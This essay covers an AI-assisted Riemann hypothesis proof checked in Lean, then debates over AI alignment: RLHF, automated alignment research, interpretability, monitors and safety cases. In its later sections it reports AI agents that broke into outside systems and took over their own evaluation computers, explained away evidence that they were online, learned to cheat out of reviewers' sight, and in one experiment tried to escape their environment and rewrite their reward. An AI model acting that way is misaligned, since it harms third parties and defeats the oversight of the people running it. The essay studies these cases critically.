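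### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below one million. If each whole number $x$ had an independent chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime, we would expect about 78,627, which is 129 too many. According to the Riemann hypothesis, the error in this estimate for primes up to $n$ never grows much beyond $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 here.

Bernhard Riemann traced the error to the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. Each relevant zero adds a wave whose height grows like $n^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is one of the zero's two coordinates. Riemann conjectured that $\beta$ is always 1/2, which would put all these zeros on a single "critical line".

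In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Claude failed but raised the share of zeros known to be on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The paper, credited to Claude (2026), combines the formula linking primes to zeros, earlier research on the spacing of zeros, and a nineteenth-century theorem about matrices. According to TechSpot, the people involved mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going". James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. Since he saw a new idea in a paper built from known methods, combining known methods and having a new idea can't be strict alternatives.

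Claude's result set no limit on how far the other zeros might be from the line. On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away. This caps $\beta$ at 7/8; nobody had previously proved any cap below 1. For the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, the new cap limits the error in the estimated count to something like 10²¹. The full hypothesis would limit it to something like 10¹².

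Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis on November 20, along with a generalized version for a wider family of functions. He had started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

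Stepanov used calculus to show that the zeros repeat, but calculus doesn't work on whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge calls the transformations theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, in his statement, reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude suggested using a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to study the primes up to $X$, which means a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this detail to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

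Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) but smaller than a million must be zero. The proof constructs far more elaborate objects that are highly divisible but can't be large, and this eventually leads to the exponent 1/2. It uses elliptic curves and theta functions, whose connection with the distribution of primes Root.cz calls surprising.

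This fits Tao's second possibility, a new connection, better than his first. A code analysis in ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* found that the final argument makes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet entered into the proof-checking software. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also said that the proof builds on decades of research, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*.

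But the step from those materials to a proof was enormous. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called October's result a "colossal shock", and he describes November's as "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Mathematicians might also decide later that the long chain of lifts is a new concept in its own right. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further families of zeta functions, but the extension depends on three outside theorems that people still have to check against the literature. If the method keeps working on new problems, the case for calling it a concept will get stronger.

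It's also hard to say how much of the insight was Claude's. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days, and he chose the approach. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He hasn't published his prompts or his computing budget, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

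### What a Lean proof certifies

Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of code instead of an article. He wrote them with Claude in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean translates a proof into very small logical steps, and a short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business.

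Mathematicians wanted such an auditor because human referees struggle with very long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that grocers' usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. After four years, twelve referees could say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then organized a computer check, which took from 2003 to 2014. Checking the Riemann proof took about a day, because it was already written in a form that computers can read.

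A week before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any proof that Lean has checked. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through them.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained it, and experts had vetted it |
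| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found no difference |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it |

The first question needs human judgment, because a formal statement can differ from what people take it to mean. In Mathlib, for example, "1/0 = 0" is a valid theorem because division by zero is defined to give zero. A careless definition could similarly make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivial.

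The last question matters because the kernel is itself a program. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that bugs in it have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs, but he saw no sign of this here. When he wrote, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but several without one had been retracted. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof have also been formally proved, assuming only set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

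Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The evidence that the proof is correct is therefore about as good as mathematical evidence gets.

### What the Riemann proof leaves unexplained

None of these checks shows why the hypothesis is true. Maynard was "super excited" about the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying", and noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge is still learning parts of the argument. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that he didn't fully understand.

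The Lean code contains a complete and correct argument, but nobody has been able to understand it. This is a different kind of ignorance from that about batch normalization, which worked even though its published explanation was wrong.

Shortening the code helped somewhat. Volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorem didn't use, but this would have removed only about 8 percent, and their trimmed version never compiled. On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, a cut of 99.6 percent. He replaced each definition with its full contents to turn the proof into one flat argument, looked for steps to simplify, and then grouped the result into definitions again. This exposed redundancies hidden across separate files, though some parts needed entirely new arguments. The new code builds in an hour or two on an ordinary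 computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one.

Even at 76,000 lines, the proof is written for a machine, and no mathematician had read it through when Sernau released it. His group also published an edition of about 300,000 lines with more guidance for readers, since the shortest possible code is often harder to follow. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) had already identified the general problem in *ProofOptimizer*, for which they trained a language model to simplify formal proofs. Such proofs can run to thousands of lines, which makes them hard to understand and limits what mathematicians can learn from them.

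Rubinstein has been trying to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three companies' AI programs. His 265-page draft of November 22 derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, and takes some of what it needs from the Lean code. Other people have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the work, and nobody has fully reviewed them independently. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

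AI proofs don't have to be this opaque. Also in November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture means that for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with reading exponentially less of the input than an ordinary computer. That proof also has a Lean certificate, and human experts have worked through and understood it. Experts may just need more time to understand the Riemann proof, and Alpöge expects that people will simplify it massively.

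Much of the proof's value to mathematicians depends on that work. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, as saying that a correct and understood proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", completing a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. A certificate alone settles the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis, but it doesn't complete the dictionary.

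A second proof may soon be available to compare with the AI proof. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI and released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, said that the draft takes a completely different approach and is credible, without major gaps. If the proof holds up, it will show that a person working alone could prove the hypothesis, which would make the AI proof weaker evidence of superhuman insight.

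### Asking questions and founding fields

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published on August 23, Toby Ord accepts that AI is automating proof but thinks the deepest mathematics lies elsewhere. He argues that mathematicians also have to decide what to ask, and that there are far too many possible questions to go through them all. An alphabet of 60 symbols gives $60^{20}$, or about 4 × 10³⁵, strings of just 20 symbols. Even if only a tiny fraction of them made sense, a machine that settled a million a second could never get through them. Mathematicians somehow find important questions while considering only a minute share of the unimportant ones, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this. He adds that nobody has a good benchmark for this ability, so developers also lack a reward for training it.

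Ord ranks the founding of new fields higher still. Probability theory and the geometries of curved and higher-dimensional spaces let people ask questions they previously had no way to state. He thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of the new geometries to Euclid in an afternoon, by drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. More computing power or longer proofs would not obviously have helped.

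The autumn results don't bear on the part about new fields, because people had posed all the famous questions that AI answered. These include two old problems in optimization that OpenAI solved on November 24. One was whether linear programming has a fast method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the size of the numbers involved. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes and turned out to be false.

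The Riemann proof weakens Ord's point about questions, though. A long proof requires asking many intermediate questions, such as how many lifts to chain together, and there are too many possible questions to try at random. By Alpöge's account, Claude repeatedly chose well in the final stretch. Choosing a promising step toward a known goal is easier than choosing the goal, but it takes some of the same skill.

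In interviews before the autumn, Tao and Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos 3Blue1Brown, said another difficulty is that a good new concept can take a very long time to recognize. Tao gave an example from astronomy in *Terence Tao*, his March conversation with Patel. Copernicus was right to put the sun at the center of the solar system, but he gave the planets circular orbits, and his theory predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient one. A judge who scored theories only by their predictions would have rejected it. Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses after years of failing to fit the orbits to a nest of regular solids, but he couldn't explain his laws. Isaac Newton explained them about a century later.

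Sanderson, talking to Patel in mid-2026, distinguished bridging two known fields from "building a new mountain". His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Its proof connects elliptic curves with functions called modular forms, and mathematicians had to develop both subjects before anyone could ask how they were related. Sanderson thought AI should be good at bridges because it knows every field. He suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved this way, because in the 1970s the physicist Freeman Dyson had recognized a formula about its zeros as one used in the study of atomic nuclei. Judging by what people have worked out so far, Sanderson was right that a bridge might be enough, though this one led to elliptic curves.

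Their argument also limits what Ord can conclude from the lack of evidence. If mathematicians need decades to recognize a great concept, they can't yet tell whether an AI produced one in 2026.

Tao's expectations about proof were too cautious. In October, after the Navier–Stokes result, he suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. The proof came about a month later. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement.

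Patel quoted Ord a week before the Riemann proof but drew a different conclusion. He argued that because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or start new fields, it can evidently get very far without those abilities. He thinks AI companies need them less than mathematicians do, since companies can test whether a method works, whereas mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly because attempts to prove them may lead to new theories.

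The comparison is good, but a machine-learning experiment is a much less reliable test than Lean. Lean accepts a correct step immediately and at any scale, while a good training idea can look modest in small experiments, as the transformer did. Deep networks also had a version of Copernicus's problem, because an automated researcher in the early 2000s would have abandoned them if it kept only the changes that improved its scores.

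## Does making AI safe need a conceptual breakthrough?

A company can test a cheaper way to train models by running an experiment. Testing for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is harder because a system can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Some researchers think present methods will succeed with enough work, while others think researchers must first understand the systems they are building.

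Few people still expect models to become aligned on their own as they grow. In *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, the podcaster Liron Shapira quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that he had always expected alignment to "just fall out" but no longer believes it will.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on alchemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who adopted "magic" as a label for steps he couldn't explain, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present techniques and understanding. Their claim is about missing concepts, because they think the field lacks the knowledge to do alignment but don't call it impossible.

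Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its parameters. Training also rewards behavior without determining the goal behind it. Humans evolved to like sweet food because it supplied energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. Someone who knew only that evolution rewards survival and reproduction could hardly have predicted diet soda. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be helpful to end up with a similarly strange goal, one that only coincided with helpfulness during training. If the AI were also smarter than people, it would have a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so.

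They conclude that people have to get it right the first time. Developers can make as many mistakes as they like on systems too weak to defeat them, but whatever they learn has to hold for the first system strong enough to do so, and nobody will be around to fix a mistake there. One of the book's comparisons is with space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't repair after launch.

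The book also compares current alignment work to alchemy, as Ali Rahimi had compared machine learning in general. Rahimi wanted better experiments, but Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop, because an alchemist's mistakes didn't poison the whole world and they think mistakes with AI could. Yann LeCun answered Rahimi that engineers built good steam engines long before thermodynamics, but this doesn't address the danger of a global failure. Boilers exploded and killed people throughout the nineteenth century, but the damage was local, so engineers could study the wreckage and build better ones.

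Much therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. In early aviation, what the Wrights learned about control on gliders served them well in a powered airplane. But when Samuel Langley enlarged a model that flew, the full-size version fell into a river. AI developers can rely on earlier lessons if each model is only a little more capable than the last and fails in similar ways, but not if some model is able to do things that change how it behaves.

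Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing when they infer that nothing like present techniques could succeed. Their evidence is mainly that nobody has a convincing plan. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reasoned similarly from the absence of any proposal for teaching a machine about playpens, and he turned out to be wrong. But the stakes were lower for translation, where a wrong forecast cost some research funding. Anyone who gives Yudkowsky and Soares's argument even a 10 percent chance of being right has a strong reason for caution, so the book's case for stopping doesn't depend on being as certain as its title.

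### Prosaic alignment

In his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI alignment", Paul Christiano started instead from the possibility that people could soon build AGI by scaling up known methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, without discovering anything new about how intelligence works. He called this prosaic AGI and argued that alignment researchers should plan for it. He reasoned that they already knew roughly what such a system would look like and could start work, and that if they waited for a theory of intelligence, AGI might arrive first.

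Christiano wrote that nobody knew how to align a prosaic AGI and that building one might not teach anybody how, although people sometimes use "prosaic alignment" to mean that alignment is ordinary engineering. His assumption was about capability, that AGI might be built without a conceptual breakthrough. It has held up well so far, since the leading models are still transformers trained on text and then with reinforcement learning.

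Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent the best-known prosaic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

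If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce high-scoring answers. The method works for something as vague as helpfulness because nobody has to write down what a good answer is.

RLHF is a good example of how far a company can get without understanding. It turned models that continued text into chatbots that more than a billion people use. But the reward model learns what people approve of, which includes some answers that only look right. This problem should get worse as models take on work that their judges can't follow. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano himself calls RLHF "extremely difficult to scale" and expects that it "will probably break down at some point".

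### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of AI taking over would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the actual odds are better, because companies probably won't take the fastest route. He says the estimate is his opinion and isn't based on a model or a set of comparable cases.

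He worries that a model rewarded for high scores in training may come to pursue the score itself, even by cheating, and that punishing the cheating can make things worse. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts a model cheats clumsily 90 times and skillfully 10 times, and that reviewers catch every clumsy cheat and no skillful one. Training will eliminate the clumsy cheating while rewarding the skillful kind. The reviewers will then see no cheating and may believe they've solved the problem.

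As a warning, he cites a real case from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same path that a takeover attempt would, differing mainly in that they didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

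The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that such an incident with a far more capable model could snowball, but he lists ways in which it might not. For example, the AI might lose interest after getting its reward, or people might notice in time. He thinks many people doubt that an incident would snowball, and that this explains much of the disagreement about risk. The doubt is reasonable, because no incident so far has snowballed.

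In the interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of losing control over AI in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to progress much more slowly than it did. He would pause progress on training methods until security and alignment catch up.

He doesn't say a conceptual breakthrough is necessary. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and thinks developers need more time to work on them. Although he told the field to plan around known methods, he spends most of his own effort on a new theoretical approach, meant as a backup in case today's methods fail completely. BetaKit reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.

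Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that the present course is dangerous, but they disagree about what a delay would be for. Christiano thinks companies could use it to improve and test methods they already have. Yudkowsky and Soares think those methods are the wrong kind of approach, and that more time spent on them would mostly produce more of what they call alchemy.

### Having AI do the alignment research

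The companies' best-known plan is to have AI do the safety research. OpenAI announced its version in July 2023, writing that steering systems much smarter than people would take "scientific and technical breakthroughs". It formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, and set a four-year deadline for solving the problem. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. OpenAI would then run this researcher on vast amounts of compute and use it to align later AI systems step by step.

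Both leaders left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he has continued to work toward automated alignment research.

The plan contains several steps, and people know much more about some than about others.

| Step | What people can specify | What they can't yet say |
|---|---|---|
| Build an AI researcher | Pretraining and reinforcement learning, which already produce models that do much of the work of AI research | Whether its judgment is good enough to choose what to investigate |
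| Train it on work that people can't judge unaided | Other AI systems point out errors, so that a person has less to check | Whether this still works when both systems know more than the person |
| Check that it is aligned | Staged tests, monitors, and probes of its internal activity | How well good behavior in tests predicts behavior elsewhere |
| Test the checks | Deliberately train a badly behaved model and see whether the checks catch it | Whether natural misbehavior looks like the planted kind |
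| Have it align a superintelligence | Nothing beyond the instruction | What a solution would look like, or how anyone would recognize one |

The last row is a placeholder in the sense used for Victor Yngve's translation plan. It's as if his plan had included a box labeled "hire someone who understands German". Daniel Dennett would have called it a loan of intelligence, because it relies on a clever researcher where it should give an explanation.

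Leaving a gap for an AI to fill isn't always a mistake. Levent Alpöge didn't know how many lifts his proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed, and Claude worked it out. He could rely on the answer, whatever Claude's motives or abilities, because Lean checked every step. No such program exists for alignment. A researcher can prove a theorem about a simplified model of training, but has to judge whether it applies to the real system.

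Christiano also uses the comparison with mathematics to warn about speed. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if machine learning had a surge like the one in mathematics in October, though he concedes that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on compute. He also expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. If he's right, companies may have little choice but to rely on AI.

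Leike's argument for the plan goes back to essays he wrote in 2022, while at OpenAI. He proposed what he called a minimal viable product for alignment, meaning a system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research. It wouldn't need to be smarter than people or safe in every situation. He also argued that checking research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise a system whose work they couldn't have done themselves.

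An automated researcher's usefulness depends heavily on how well people check its proposals. Suppose it produces 100 proposals, of which 5 are sound, and human reviewers accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the flawed ones. On average, they would accept 4.5 sound proposals and 9.5 flawed ones, so only about a third of the accepted proposals would be sound. If they accepted only 1 percent of the flawed ones, that share would rise to about 83 percent.

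The history of deep learning suggests that reviewers aren't very careful. Nearly everyone who trained image networks accepted the original explanation of batch normalization for about three years before anyone published a direct test, which contradicted it. That explanation was an honest mistake, and an AI system trying to get its work accepted could make a flawed proposal considerably more persuasive.

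Yudkowsky and Soares object to the plan for another reason. They think an AI too weak to be dangerous probably can't solve a problem that has defeated people, and one able to solve it is already dangerous. Leike can answer that a system may be very good at research without being able to take over, and that a million tireless researchers of ordinary talent could do a lot. The mathematics of 2026 gives him some support, since models solved famous problems while still failing at plenty of ordinary work, though a machine could check the answers to those problems.

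The plan's step-by-step approach adds a difficulty, because each generation of AI has to align the next. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of success and the outcomes are independent, ten in a row succeed about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they succeed about 90 percent of the time. The chance could improve as the researchers get better, and the plan's supporters are counting on that, but nobody has measured it for even one handover.

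In January 2026 Leike wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable. He cited automated audits, in which one AI system tests another in many staged situations. Newer models had misbehaved less often in these audits. This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but events the following summer showed that such audits could miss problems.

### How far understanding has come

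Researchers could rely less on audits if they could see what a model is doing inside. Interpretability research tries to find out, and it originally aimed for a complete account. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares that account to thermodynamics, which came after the steam engine. Engineers who understood a network could find the part responsible for deception and turn it down, instead of testing the model from outside and watching what happens, as they do today.

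Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one thing, such as cats. Most didn't seem to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* tells how they found a better account in 2023, in which combinations of neurons carry the meaning. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A layer of 10,000 neurons has almost 50 million pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few are in use at once. (If all three neurons fire, nobody can tell which two concepts are meant.)

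By 2024 and 2025 the results were less clear. Different teams mapped the same model and got different maps. A combination that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text that was merely awe-inspiring, or that had no visible connection to God. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did as well.

The simplest method, a linear probe, doesn't require understanding how the model works. A researcher records neuron activity while the model processes text about cats in many contexts, then averages the results. For three neurons, the averages might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new passage, a program multiplies each neuron's activity by its average and adds up the products. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) gives 0.67, so the passage probably involves cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives 0.08. Like Balmer's formula, the probe can predict without explaining,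 and it may fail without warning on a kind of text that the researcher never recorded.

The two best-known company teams have since lowered their aims. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favor of problems it could solve directly and measure (Smith 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Anthropic's team made a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

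Jack Lindsey, who works on the team, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but building tools that translate its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The change is partly a response to need. Developers have been able to watch for trouble by reading a model's chain of thought, but Lindsey fears that this will stop working as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

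Yudkowsky and Soares could cite all this as confirmation that companies don't understand the AI systems they have grown. It's strong evidence that the companies won't reach full understanding on their own timetable, but weaker evidence that nobody can reach it, because a team may drop a promising long-term project when it has urgent short-term ones.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that neural networks are far easier to understand than people had thought. One of his examples is a neuron, famous since 2017, that responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. With better tools, he found that it detects V-shaped things. He thinks researchers had been looking for human categories, but the network had learned different ones.

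In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes figures from Cammarata, who counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of these responses have one main job and another 7 percent have two. Some OpenAI employees greeted the work as a historic moment, while interpretability researchers tended to call it fine. Mowshowitz's view is between the two, and he warns that the 90 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower earlier estimates. By his reading, Yudkowsky became slightly less pessimistic.

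A slight change seems about right. Researchers could know what most neurons do and still not understand what the model is doing, just as a person can look up every word in a contract without seeing what the parties intend. But they can check Cammarata's claim on other models, with AI agents doing most of the work, so they should soon know whether it holds.

### What engineering has achieved and missed

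In the meantime, companies test models and fix what goes wrong. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 show fairly well what that approach can do. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a long assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them online.

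When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it attributed them mostly to this operational failure, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that explanation after a closer look and concluded that the models had shown what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. They had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks even where this could do harm.

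Anthropic reached that view by experiment. It restarted the most worrying run, by Claude Mythos 5, from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When the edits made a simulation less plausible, the model more often acknowledged that real people might come to harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. These are the kind of experiments Rahimi asked for, and they overturned a plausible explanation within two months.

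The assessment contains evidence for both sides. The models stayed on their assigned tasks, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done, and one stopped when it realized that its target was real. But Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, because it had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic is working to close that gap and thinks others probably remain.

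Testing shows how a model behaves only in situations like those tested. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs in similar situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in nine of 43 runs (21 percent) during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on.

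Anthropic also reconstructed the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. If each later generation cut the rate by the same proportion, it would fall below 1 in 1,000 after six more generations. However, the newer models misbehaved only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

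Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of biased reasoning, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it. Anthropic suspects that this explains some of the improvement in newer models. The method seems to work even though the problem isn't fully understood, as was the case with batch normalization.

Anthropic knows more about a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task properly. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month in April and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. The company then deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that models could cheat at. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and rewrite its own reward. The same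 model did nothing comparable before that training.

That experiment counts in favor of known methods. It identifies one cause of dangerous behavior, which companies can address by repairing the exercises. Anthropic doesn't claim that this is the only cause, and expects other forms of misalignment to appear.

### Safety cases

OpenAI wants to replace scattered tests with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already require them. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing a major reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

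OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, applies the idea throughout a model's path from research to release. Researchers work with a new model on isolated computers. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before staff can use it more widely, then monitors its behavior. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report, OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases. The company had learned from the Hugging Face incident that it couldn't rely on isolation alone. In September, it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after another model got limited internet access. It has since built a control room that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

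None of this requires anyone to understand the model, but the layers do have to fail independently. Suppose a model tries something harmful in 1 run out of 100, its isolation fails 1 time in 100, and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 100. If these failures are independent, harm gets through once in a million runs. If whatever makes the model attempt harm also makes the monitor miss it, the monitor adds nothing and harm gets through once in 10,000 runs.

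Anthropic ran a monitor that reads a model's reasoning on records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably. A good safety case would have to show which of its layers a model's reasoning can mislead.

OpenAI says it's hard to make these arguments as rigorous as in aviation because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Yudkowsky distrusted both "emergence" and "complexity" as cover for skipped steps, but OpenAI uses the words to admit the gap that is in dispute. An aircraft engineer knows why a larger wing needs a stronger spar and can calculate how much stronger, but an AI developer can't yet calculate how the next model will misbehave.

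Altman and OpenAI go further in an essay described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding, a difficulty that a breakthrough in alignment wouldn't remove. They propose limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people.

Critics think the companies are still too comfortable. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz complains that much of Anthropic believes "that all the problems are prosaic". His evidence is his own conversations, and Anthropic's published position is less confident. The company calls alignment "unsettled science" and supports a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz makes a better point in a later post, that even people who expect an aligned superintelligence have no good plan for what to do with one.

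### Which facts would move each side

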